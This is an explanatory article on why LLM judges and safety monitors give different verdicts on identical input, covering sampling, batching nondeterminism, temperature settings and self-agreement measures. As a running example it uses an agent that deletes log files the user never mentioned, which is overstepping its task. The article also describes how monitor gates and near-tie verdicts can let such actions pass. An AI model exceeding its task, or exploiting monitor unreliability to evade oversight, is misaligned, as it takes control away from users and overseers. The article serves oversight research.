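# Run-to-run inconsistency in language model judgments used for oversight

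## How language models serve as judges, and what it means for a judge to be inconsistent

A language model acts as a judge, also called a grader, when someone asks it to grade, compare or classify pieces of work, or to make a recommendation about them. The work is usually another model's answer or a record of another model's actions. The judge's output on one item is a verdict, which can be a score, a label, a preference, or a pass-or-fail decision. Developers use judges because human reading is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended writing.

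The practice spread from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues released MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots, and coined the name "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Researchers validated these judges mainly by measuring how closely their verdicts matched human ratings, typically with one verdict per item. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) observe that such studies often omit a more basic measure, how well a judge agrees with itself over several runs with the same settings, and that existing benchmarks do not report self-agreement for the human raters either.

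Loosely, a judge is inconsistent when its verdict changes but the work it is judging does not. This definition covers several faults with different causes. Repeating the judgment fixes some of these faults but has no effect on others.

### Evaluation, monitoring and reward

An evaluation gives a model a fixed set of tasks and grades the results. HealthBench, for example, is a set of health-related prompts with marking criteria that physicians wrote. For *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automatically written marking schemes, researchers sampled three answers to each of 500 HealthBench prompts at every stage of a model's training that they tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, acted as the judge, scoring the 1,500 answers from each stage by deciding whether they met the physicians' criteria.

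A monitor is a judge that reads the transcripts or actions of an AI system and flags those that need attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one for the company's programming agent, a classifier that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. A rule that turns verdicts into a decision, like this one, is called a gate. Most gates use a threshold, the score or count at which the decision changes.

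Anthropic also used a model to grade past sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged. The model scored each one for harm from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic then reported the share of sessions that scored 7 or above and involved harm the user had not explicitly asked for. If a session scores 6 on one run and 7 on the next, whether it is counted can depend on which run is used. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a "model-based reviewer" as one layer of monitoring for its internal agents. The reviewer comes after probes on a model's internal activity and before an agent that investigates, and a human responds at the end.

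Developers use judges' verdicts as rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, each answer is scored, and the training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A model that supplies these scores is called a reward model. It may be trained specifically for scoring, or it may be an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, describes a reward model of the second kind. For mathematics, a program compares the answer with a reference, and for code, it runs tests. Neither method suits general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage for the reasoning models. For chat, the judge is Qwen3 32B with its step-by-step thinking switched off, and it gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The algorithm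 then subtracts the average score for all answers to the same prompt from each answer's score. The difference determines how strongly, and in which direction, that answer changes the model.

The same model can serve two of these purposes at once. In the *Rubricon* experiment, the Gemini model that marked the final evaluation had also scored answers during training, though with different marking schemes. Any bias it had, such as leniency toward long answers, could therefore have raised both the reward and the evaluation score.

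### Scoring one response, or choosing between two

Pointwise judging scores one response alone, as in the Olmo 3 case. Pairwise judging chooses the better of two. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another language model, describes a pairwise reward method in which a reasoning model compares each new response with a fixed reference response and outputs the likelihood that the new one wins. The training system converts that number into a win rate under the Bradley–Terry model. This standard model of contests gives every competitor a strength $s$ and sets the chance that A beats B at $e^{s_A}/(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})$. The two formats can overlap. With one pairwise prompt in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), used for tasks without a checkable answer, the judge gives a score from 0 to 10 to capture finer differences in quality.

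The choice of format matters because a judge told to name the better response may well name one even when it would give both the same score. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for preferences that seem decisive even though the two responses' scores hardly differ.

### A verdict is one draw from a distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at zero the software always takes the likeliest token. Many judges write out some reasoning before the verdict, so an early draw can steer everything after it. The chance of a pass is therefore a sum over all the lines of reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

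$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{pass} \mid r)$

Sending a request once yields only one draw from the judge's possible outputs. Yagubyan therefore defines a trial as a random mapping. Its inputs are the question, the two responses, the prompt template and the judge's settings, including temperature and response order. Its output is A, B or a tie, or a score from 1 to 10 in pointwise mode.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent deletes old log files that the user never mentioned, and reports this at the end. A judge has to pass the transcript unless the agent exceeded its task. The judge receives the same prompt ten times and returns seven passes and three fails.

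The flip rate, meaning the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, is 3/10. If the underlying chance of a pass is 0.7, two fresh runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, not much higher than the 0.5 for two fair coin flips. Ten runs are too few to estimate the chance of a pass precisely. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for seven passes in ten is about 0.35 to 0.93, so "fail" could still turn out to be the more common verdict. The transcript is a near tie, an item so close to the decision boundary that small disturbances change the verdict. A pipeline that runs the judge only once stores "pass" or "fail" with no record that the item was a near tie.

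### True quality, systematic error and random error

A simple model from measurement theory separates what repetition can fix from what it cannot:

observed score = true quality + systematic error + random error

True quality is the score that a perfect application of the relevant standard would give. Systematic error is the part of the judge's deviation from true quality that repeats on every run. Random error is the part that varies from run to run and averages to zero.

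Suppose the judge of the log-file transcript now gives a score out of 10, with a pass mark of 6. Suppose also that the transcript deserves 5.8, a narrow fail, that the judge scores cases like this one 0.4 too high on average, and that its random error has a standard deviation of 0.4. Ten runs might then return 6.3, 5.9, 6.5, 6.1, 5.5, 6.8, 6.2, 5.8, 6.4 and 6.5. Seven of them reach the pass mark. Their mean is 6.2, which equals the deserved 5.8 plus the 0.4 of leniency. If the random error follows a normal distribution, the long-run pass rate is 69 percent.

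Averaging $n$ independent runs divides the standard deviation of the random error by $\sqrt{n}$ but does not change the leniency. With 25 runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.08 and the average clears the pass mark more than 99 percent of the time, so the averaged verdict is highly consistent but incorrect. Without the leniency, the average of 25 runs would fall below the pass mark just as often.

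How much either error matters depends on the item and on the use. This judge would fail a transcript that deserves 8 only if its random error were six standard deviations below average, which in practice never happens. Leniency that is equal for all responses cancels in a pairwise comparison, and when the group average is subtracted, as in *Olmo 3*. It does not cancel at a gate, where it pushes every near tie the same way. Leniency that favours some responses over others does not cancel in any of these settings.

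Treating each verdict as a true value plus random error is a simplification. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) applies the statistics of psychological testing to repeated verdicts and lists the assumptions this requires: error does not depend on the true value, errors are independent from run to run, and all runs measure the same underlying quantity. Independence is plausible for separate requests with identical settings. It is less plausible that error is unrelated to the true value, because error can only lower the score of an answer that deserves 10 out of 10, and a pass/fail verdict on an item that deserves a pass can be wrong only by failing it. For labels such as pass/fail, it is safer to think of each item as having its own probability of a wrong verdict.

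Schroeder and Wood-Doughty use "true" judgment to mean the judge's own underlying judgment, which is easy to confuse with true quality. In the equation above, this judgment is true quality plus systematic error, so for the log-file transcript it is 6.2, not 5.8.

### Four faults that are easy to confuse

A judge can return different verdicts on identical input, as with the seven passes and three fails. This inconsistency is purely random error. Haldar and Hockenmaier call consistency across identical requests self-reliability or intra-rater reliability. A plainer name is self-agreement, the share of identical repeats that return the same verdict.

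A verdict can also change when someone swaps the two responses or paraphrases the instructions. The judge may give the same verdict every time it sees a given version of the question, yet its verdicts on the two versions may contradict each other. This is a systematic error that depends on the form of the question. A familiar example is position bias, in which the judge prefers a response because of where it appears in the prompt.

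Different judges can disagree with each other even when each gives the same judgment on every run. If the item has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to identify which. Agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, since two models can share a bias. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, separately tests how stable one judge is across repeated runs and whether different judge models reach consistent evaluations.

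Finally, a judge can be wrong. Showing this requires outside evidence, such as an answer key, expert ratings or a later outcome. People can measure the other three faults without such evidence, which is probably one reason they sometimes use those measurements as a proxy for correctness.

Published terms don't match these distinctions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), "self-consistency" means that a judge gives the same evaluation after a paraphrase or a translation. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), it means agreement across repeats of the same input, and "flip rate" means the share of items on which the verdict changes with the order of the responses. Yagubyan uses "flip rate" for repeated trials, but also shuffles the order of the responses across those trials, so a flip can come from chance or from position. Shuffling makes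 position bias behave like random error, which averaging can then remove, but it also makes a flip rate hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenters held fixed.

### Stable and wrong, or unstable and right on average

Imagine four judges of the log-file transcript, which deserves 5.8 against a pass mark of 6. The right verdict is a fail.

| | Random error small (standard deviation 0.05) | Random error large (standard deviation 0.4) |
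|---|---|---|
| No systematic error | Fails it on practically every run: stable and right | Fails it on 69% of runs: unstable, right on average |
| Too lenient by 0.4 | Passes it on practically every run: stable and wrong | Passes it on 69% of runs: unstable, wrong on average |

Two runs agree almost always when random error is small and 57 percent of the time when it is large, whether or not the judge is lenient. Identical repeats therefore cannot distinguish a lenient judge from an accurate one, no matter how many are run.

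On this transcript, an overseer who can run a judge many times therefore does better with the noisy judge that has no leniency than with the steady lenient one, because a majority vote over enough runs of the noisy judge gives the right verdict. The steady judge gives the wrong verdict only on transcripts that deserve a score between 5.6 and 6. The number of transcripts in that range depends on the workload and can't be inferred from the judge's self-agreement.

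Some researchers set the temperature to zero and fix the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, then treat the repeatable results as evidence of reliability. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty object that this yields only "fixed randomness". The judge that passed the transcript seven times in ten might now pass it every time, even though the model still assigns a substantial probability to a fail. They also distinguish calibration from reliability. A judge that states 90 percent confidence and is right nine times in ten is well calibrated, but it can still return different verdicts on the same item.

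*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has each judge score every response three times and reports the spread of those scores separately from their correlation with human ratings. Human ratings also contain random error. Suppose a person errs at random on one pass/fail item in ten. A judge that never errs will match that person's verdicts only 90 percent of the time, and a judge that errs independently at the same rate will match them 82 percent of the time. One rating from each is not enough to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judge. Having the person rate the same items again would help, because the disagreement between their two sets of ratings, 18 percent in this example, would reflect only the person's own errors.

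## Why the same request can return a different verdict

The judge passed the log-file transcript seven times and failed it three times on identical input. Random sampling of the judge's words may explain some of this variation, but not all of it, because verdicts sometimes change even when developers turn sampling off.

### Sampling

For every token it might write next, a model computes a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. The software converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, after dividing each logit by the temperature $T$:

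$p_i = \dfrac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over every token the model knows. If only two tokens are in play, "pass" and "fail", the result depends only on the gap $d$ between their logits:

$P(\text{pass}) = \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$

Suppose the logit for "pass" is 0.85 higher than the logit for "fail". At a temperature of 1, the judge passes the transcript 70 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 85 percent, and raises the chance that two runs agree from 58 to 74 percent. In a clear case, with a gap of 5, the chance of a pass is already 99.3 percent at a temperature of 1, so lowering the temperature makes little difference. The formula does not cover a temperature of zero, where the judge does not sample.

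This describes a judge that answers with a single word. If the judge reasons first, its opening words can affect the verdict far more than the final draw of the verdict word. Suppose the judge begins 70 percent of the time by noting that the user asked for disk space, and 30 percent of the time by noting that the user never mentioned log files. It passes the transcript 95 percent of the time after the first opening and 10 percent of the time after the second, so the overall chance of a pass is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 70 percent.

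In this example, the judge appears confident on every run. The reasoning it has already written nearly determines the verdict, so the final word usually has a probability of 90 percent or more. Reading that probability as the judge's confidence would miss most of the uncertainty, which came from the opening sentence.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much temperature affects one judge's scores. The judge rated answers for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on a scale from −10 to +10. The researchers made the answers by repeatedly asking a model to rewrite a neutral answer to be more or less sycophantic. They had the judge score 30 answers, ten neutral and ten from each extreme, five times each at three temperatures.

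| Temperature | Average spread of an answer's five scores (standard deviation) | Median spread | Rank correlation of average score with intended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The spread grew about fifteenfold, but the ranking of the answers by average score held steady. This ranking was easy to preserve because a spread of one point could rarely move an answer from one level to another. When a judge scored the full set of answers, the averages for these three levels were about −9, 6 and 9.5. A ranking of answers that differ by half a point would probably have been less stable. The variation was also uneven. The medians show that at a temperature of 0.5, at least half of the answers got the same score all five times.

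### Rounding and batching

At temperature zero, the spread in that test was small but nonzero. A judge at that setting always picks the token with the highest logit, so its output can change only if the logits change.

The same request can return a different verdict because computers round. Floating-point numbers, the format in which models do their arithmetic, keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which a computer adds them can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant decimal digits can get two different totals for 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real formats use binary digits but have the same property. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post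 by Horace He for Thinking Machines Lab, includes a test that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produces 102 different totals.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and the order of addition slightly affects its logits. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, has many cores that work at once and may finish in any order. The post argues that this is mostly not why the order of addition varies, although many engineers assumed it was. Computing a token normally involves no step in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

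The order of addition varies because of other people's requests. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together in a batch, which makes better use of the chip. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work according to the batch's size. With 500 rows of numbers to add up, a kernel can give each core whole rows. With only a few rows, most cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each row among several cores and then combines their subtotals. This changes the order in which each row's numbers are added, so the rounding comes out differently. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of a widely used serving program, likewise names varying batch size as the largest source of nondeterminism.

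No text passes from one user's request to another's. If exactly the same set of requests arrived again in the same way, the server would produce the same outputs. But a user cannot see or control how busy the server is, so the result looks random to that user.

To see how large the effect could be, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model wrote 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and they kept diverging after that.

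The remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds up the numbers for one request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For some operations this only requires using one fixed method for every batch. Attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens, is harder because kernels usually need to split long texts to keep the chip busy. An ordinary kernel sets the number of pieces and might cut 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. A batch-invariant kernel sets the size of the pieces instead, giving three of 256 and one of 232, no matter what else the server is doing.

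With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the deterministic version, after some work on the attention kernel. That slowdown is considerable for a company serving millions of users, but it may be acceptable for someone running a judge on their own machines.

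Rounding differences are tiny, so a judge that answers with one word will change its verdict only if "pass" and "fail" have almost exactly equal logits. A change is more likely when the judge reasons at length first, because somewhere in a thousand tokens two words are likely to be almost tied, and a swap there changes the rest of the text, just as a random draw would. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy. In its experiments, changing the number or type of GPUs also changed the responses. A developer who moves a judge to newer hardware may therefore see some verdicts change even though the model, prompt and settings are the same.

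### Changes behind a fixed model name

Batch size varies from one request to the next, while a change to the model happens once and affects every later verdict.

Some model names are pointers, which a provider can later redirect to another model. OpenAI, for example, routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. Dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, are safer because each refers to one fixed version, but providers retire both dated models and pointers. OpenAI announced that gpt-5.2-chat-latest would shut down on August 10, 2026, after which anyone who used it as a judge would need a replacement.

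A dated model name always refers to the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training, but the software and hardware that run the model can change. According to Anthropic's documentation, these changes can produce minor differences in behaviour.

To detect a change made to a judge model last month, an overseer has to resend old requests and compare the new verdicts with the saved ones, because repeating a request today only tests the new version. If a provider's update makes a judge slightly stricter, more transcripts will fail, and the agents being monitored will seem to have become worse. Averaging more runs from the new version would only make this misleading trend look more certain.

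### One hundred requests, sent again

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (September 2026), Zhu and Zhang set out to study whether a model can tell from part of a worked arithmetic solution whether the final answer will be right. They tried to hold the judge to the standard of a scientific instrument, and before starting they wrote down how repeatable it had to be. The judge never met that requirement, and most of the paper is about why.

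In the central test, the researchers used Qwen3.7-plus as the judge, through the provider's public service. They sent it 100 requests at temperature zero, each asking for a ranking of ten candidates, and sent byte-identical requests again at least 24 hours later. They had required 99 of the 100 rankings to match exactly, but only 78 did. The model name and every other field they recorded from the provider's responses were the same on both days, so nothing in those fields indicated a problem.

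How bad this is depends on what one counts. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, so 100 rankings contain 4,500 pairwise comparisons.

| What has to match | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The complete ranking | 78 of 100 | 0.78 |
| The candidate in first place | 95 of 100 | 0.95 |
| The order of each pair | 4,436 of 4,500 | 0.986 |

All three figures describe the same replies. Swapping two neighbouring items changes a complete ranking but only one of its 45 pairs, and half of the 22 rankings that changed had exactly one such swap. If disagreements occurred independently across pairs, a pairwise agreement rate of 0.986 would leave only about 52 percent of complete rankings unchanged. The actual share was higher because the disagreements were concentrated in a few rankings.

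The right measure therefore depends on how the judgments are used. The 0.95 figure applies to a system that acts only on the winner, and the 0.78 figure to one that uses the whole ranking. Zhu and Zhang committed to the complete ranking before they saw the results. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could have used the same data to call the judge either unreliable or almost perfectly stable.

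The researchers first assumed that something had changed overnight, and called the problem "overnight drift". They tested this by sending the 100 requests five times on each of two days, with at least two hours between rounds. Waiting a day made essentially no difference. Two rounds from the same day agreed on a median of 80.5 percent of complete rankings, and two rounds from different days agreed on 80.0 percent. When they repeated the test over five more days, the figures were 81.5 and 81.0 percent. The daily figure ranged from 78 to 82.5 percent, but nothing the researchers recorded would have let them predict which day would be worst.

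The first result looked like a change behind a fixed model name, but it was run-to-run variation that repeating the test in a single afternoon would have revealed. Comparing one old verdict with one new verdict is a poor way to detect a change, because about a fifth of the complete rankings would differ anyway. The test doesn't show that such changes are rare, since it covered only seven days and used a dated version of the model.

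The researchers also sent the requests to other providers, and then to a judge on their own machine. This judge was an open model run on a serving program with its batch-invariant mode switched on. They tested it first with no other traffic, then while eight other streams of requests kept the server busy.

| Judge | Complete rankings that matched between same-day rounds |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, public service | 88% |
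| GPT-4.1, public service | 85% |
| Qwen3.7-plus, public service | 78% |
| Mistral Small, public service | 74% |
| Self-hosted open model, quiet server | 99% |
| Self-hosted open model, busy server | 89% |

The agreement figures for the self-hosted judge exclude replies that were not valid rankings. Counting those replies as disagreements lowers the figures to 93 and 83 percent. With either method, the extra traffic increased disagreement. Disagreement between valid rankings rose from 1.28 to 10.75 percent, a factor of 8.4.

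This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of rounding and batching, since batch-invariant kernels are supposed to keep traffic from affecting the output, and in Thinking Machines Lab's test all 1,000 answers were the same. Zhu and Zhang did not establish the cause. They tested one model on one type of graphics card, and the serving program's batch-invariant mode may not have covered every operation. They also give no figures for the same server with the mode off, so it is hard to tell how much the mode helped. A setting labelled deterministic therefore still needs testing under realistic traffic.

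The experiment does not prove that batching causes the variation at the public services. Traffic was enough to produce variation of a similar size on one machine, but nobody can separate batching from other causes without access to a company's servers. Some providers return a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration that handled the request, but it did not help identify the cause. Two of the four providers left it empty. OpenAI returned 19 different codes in one day, and replies with the same code agreed slightly less often than replies with different codes (85 versus 88 percent). DeepSeek returned the same code throughout, but about 12 percent of its complete rankings still changed.

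The percentages should not be read as typical rates for judges, because complete rankings are unusually fragile and many of the candidates were nearly tied. In an earlier test from the same project, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct. Its estimates barely moved when the researchers repeated the questions, with a median change of 0.007, but the rankings based on those estimates were very unstable. The median correlation between repeats was only 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order. In about 84 percent of the tasks the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so the judge had little to rank. The smallest gap between neighbouring solutions was typically less than a billionth. As the researchers acknowledge, their choice of tasks created this problem, and a judge comparing clearly different answers would do much better.

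### Temperature zero in practice

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws but not the rounding. This often reduces the variation considerably, as the sycophancy test showed, but how much remains differs from judge to judge.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Each model marked every answer three times at temperature zero, on a scale from 0 to 10 with half points. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Claude 4.6 Opus reached 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. The standard deviation of GPT-5.4 Pro's three scores for an answer averaged 0.39 points, with one outlier at 1.16.

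The researchers changed the random seed between runs, which should make no difference at temperature zero because the model does not choose tokens at random. But their test does not show that each provider applied the temperature setting. If one did not, part of the difference between the models came from ordinary sampling.

Several recent models no longer let developers choose a temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove the setting from their requests unless they have turned the model's reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow reasoning to be turned off, so their temperature cannot be set at all. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do allow it, but a developer who wants to set a judge's temperature then has to run it without reasoning. The same rule applies to the option that returns token probabilities, so when reasoning is on, a developer has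 to estimate how close "fail" came to "pass" by sending the request many times.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related settings, and warns that some values produce an error. Reasoning is always on for both models. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports the temperature setting and that OpenRouter ignores it. A developer who sets the temperature to zero there will see no error, and may mistakenly report that the judge ran at zero when it was sampling as usual.

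The documentation may not reliably describe how a provider handles such settings, either. Zhu and Zhang checked several providers and found four cases in which the documentation was wrong. For instance, some services rejected settings that they were supposed to ignore. One provider refused a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6. Sending one request a few dozen times is an inexpensive check, but the request should be one where the verdict could easily go either way, because identical replies to an easy question prove little.

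*Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026), a comparison of automatic graders, suggests what the loss of the setting could mean. The researchers used four OpenAI models to grade 23 student notebooks from one homework assignment in a machine-learning course. The notebooks mixed code, charts and written analysis, and each model graded every notebook five times.

| Model | Lowest temperature it allows | Students with the same total all five times | Largest range in one student's total |
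|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 65.2% | 1 point |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 13.0% | 5 points |

GPT-5, which has no low-temperature setting, gave only three of the 23 students the same total every time. GPT-5 mini, which also lacks this setting, gave consistent totals to no more students than GPT-5 did, and its totals varied by up to 6.5 points. Hajizada and colleagues concluded that teachers should not use such models for this kind of grading without stability checks and human review.

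The advice is sensible, but temperature may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are different models. A proper test would run one model at both settings. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1, gave only 47.8 percent of students the same total on every run, which suggests that the choice of model matters too. Even with GPT-4.1, eight students' totals varied across the five runs. A total is a strict measure, much like a complete ranking, because a change on any one question can alter it.

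### A repeatable verdict may be an unusual one

If a developer removes all of this variation by self-hosting the model, using kernels whose results don't change with server load, and setting the temperature to zero, the judge returns the same verdict on the log-file transcript every time. The developer then knows that any change in the verdict comes from a change in the input or the system, and an auditor can reproduce any past decision exactly.

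But this is still the "fixed randomness" that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty object to, and the verdict it fixes may not even be the more common one. Taking the likeliest token at each step need not lead to the likeliest verdict. Imagine that the judge has three ways to begin its reasoning about the transcript:

| Opening | Chance of this opening at temperature 1 | Chance of a pass after it |
|---|---|---|
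| The user asked for disk space | 40% | 90% |
| The user never mentioned log files | 35% | 10% |
| The agent cannot undo the deletion | 25% | 10% |

At a temperature of 1, the overall chance of a pass is 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 42 percent, so most runs fail the transcript. At a temperature of zero, if each opening starts with a different word, the judge always picks the first opening because it is the most likely, and will almost certainly pass the transcript every time. The developer then sees a consistent verdict that the same model would reach less than half the time at a temperature of 1.

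Fixing the random seed at a higher temperature has the same weakness, because a hundred identical verdicts produced this way contain no more information about the judge than the first. For public services, Zhu and Zhang recommend deciding in advance how many calls to combine, and their simulation suggests that combining a handful would remove most of the disagreement between complete rankings.

Determinism can make the error harder to deal with. When a judge samples, a near tie produces a mixture of passes and fails, and a majority vote over many runs recovers the more common verdict. A deterministic judge gives the same verdict on every run, so a near tie shows up only when the input changes. Two transcripts that differ only in a file name may get opposite verdicts. Running the judge again can't average out this error, because it is now fixed for each transcript instead of random.

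## Measuring how often a judge disagrees with itself

To measure self-agreement, an overseer sends a judge the same requests several times and counts how often the verdicts change. Choosing the requests and summarizing the counts as a number are the hard parts. The same replies can look stable or unstable depending on the measure, as Zhu and Zhang showed by analyzing one batch of rankings in three ways.

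### Running a repeat test

The test items should be a random sample of the judge's real workload, such as the transcripts a monitor reads. The measured rate of changed verdicts would be too high if the test contained only near ties and too low if it contained only obvious cases. An extra sample of items near the threshold is useful, but its results should be reported separately.

The overseer then keeps the prompt, the order of the responses, the dated model name, the temperature and the reasoning settings the same for every repeat. Each repeat should be a separate request, so that the judge's earlier verdicts are not in its context. Reply caching has to be off, because a cached reply would look like perfect agreement. The repeats should cover both busy and quiet hours, since traffic can affect the output.

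Researchers should keep every reply, including those their software cannot read. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found that judges sometimes departed from the required format, which led to parsing errors and invalid scores. Discarding such replies makes a judge look steadier than it is in use. Checking that the model has not changed during the test also helps. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had each judge score the same 12 essays at the start, partway through and at the end of data collection. These checks revealed that the hosting platform had stopped serving one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.

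Running a judge twice on each item is enough to estimate how often two runs disagree on average. With 500 items and a true disagreement rate of 20 percent, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. Finding out which items get unstable judgments takes many more runs per item.

Extra repeats cannot make up for having too few items. Yagubyan ran 50 comparisons on each of only 29 questions. For one judge, the average flip rate was 13.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.7 to 19.4. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so another 50 runs of each would barely reduce it.

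### Flip rate and the chance that two runs differ

An item's flip rate, the share of its verdicts that differ from the most common one, is easy to mistake for the chance that a second run would change the verdict. Suppose an item has a flip rate of 14 percent and only two possible verdicts. Two runs differ if the first gives the rarer verdict and the second gives the more common one, or the reverse. The chance of this is

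$2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86 \approx 0.24$

Two runs therefore give different verdicts about 24 percent of the time. Yagubyan mistakes the average flip rate of about 14 percent for this disagreement rate and concludes that one in seven evaluations would change if repeated.

For a set of items, the disagreement rate has to be calculated item by item, because an average hides how unevenly the flips are spread. In Yagubyan's data, flip rates averaged 2.9 percent for 14 questions and 23.6 percent for the other 15. Two runs would differ on about 6 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second, or roughly 21 percent overall. Counting ties would raise this estimate somewhat.

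The highest possible flip rate also rises with the number of possible verdicts, from 50 percent with two to 67 percent with three. One reasoning question in the study had a flip rate of 56 percent. Yagubyan describes this as worse than a fair 50/50 split, but the judge had three options because it could also declare a tie. Its most common verdict appeared in 44 percent of the runs, compared with about 33 percent if it had picked at random.

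Another simple measure is the share of items on which all $k$ verdicts are equal. It is easy to explain, but it falls as $k$ rises, because every extra run is another chance for a verdict to differ. An item with a 14 percent flip rate and two possible verdicts gets the same verdict in all three of three runs 64 percent of the time, but in all ten of ten runs only 22 percent of the time. Measured flip rates, by contrast, tend to be too low when there are only a few runs. The table shows what to expect from items that a judge passes exactly half the time.

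| Measure | 3 runs | 10 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 25% | 38% | 44% |
| Items with all verdicts equal | 25% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| Pairs of runs that differ | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the last measure is unaffected, on average, by the number of runs, so it is the best choice for comparing tests with different numbers of runs. It is the share of all possible pairs of runs on an item that have different verdicts. When verdicts are scores, all three measures treat a change from 7 to 8 the same as a change from 7 to 1, so the overseer should also report the size of the changes.

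### Allowing for chance and for the range of items

Raw agreement can be high simply because a judge nearly always gives the same verdict. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$\alpha = 1 - \dfrac{D_o}{D_e}$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two runs on the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole set. Every mismatch counts as 1 for labels such as pass and fail, while larger gaps count more for ordered ratings. Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

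Haldar and Hockenmaier illustrate the problem using a label that appears 95 percent of the time. Two sets of verdicts would match 90.5 percent of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90 percent is slightly worse than chance.

| | Half the verdicts are "pass" | 95% of the verdicts are "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs agree | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |

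Monitors may flag very few transcripts, so even a useless one can have high agreement between runs. For example, a monitor that flagged a random 5 percent of transcripts on each run would give the same verdict in two runs about 90 percent of the time.

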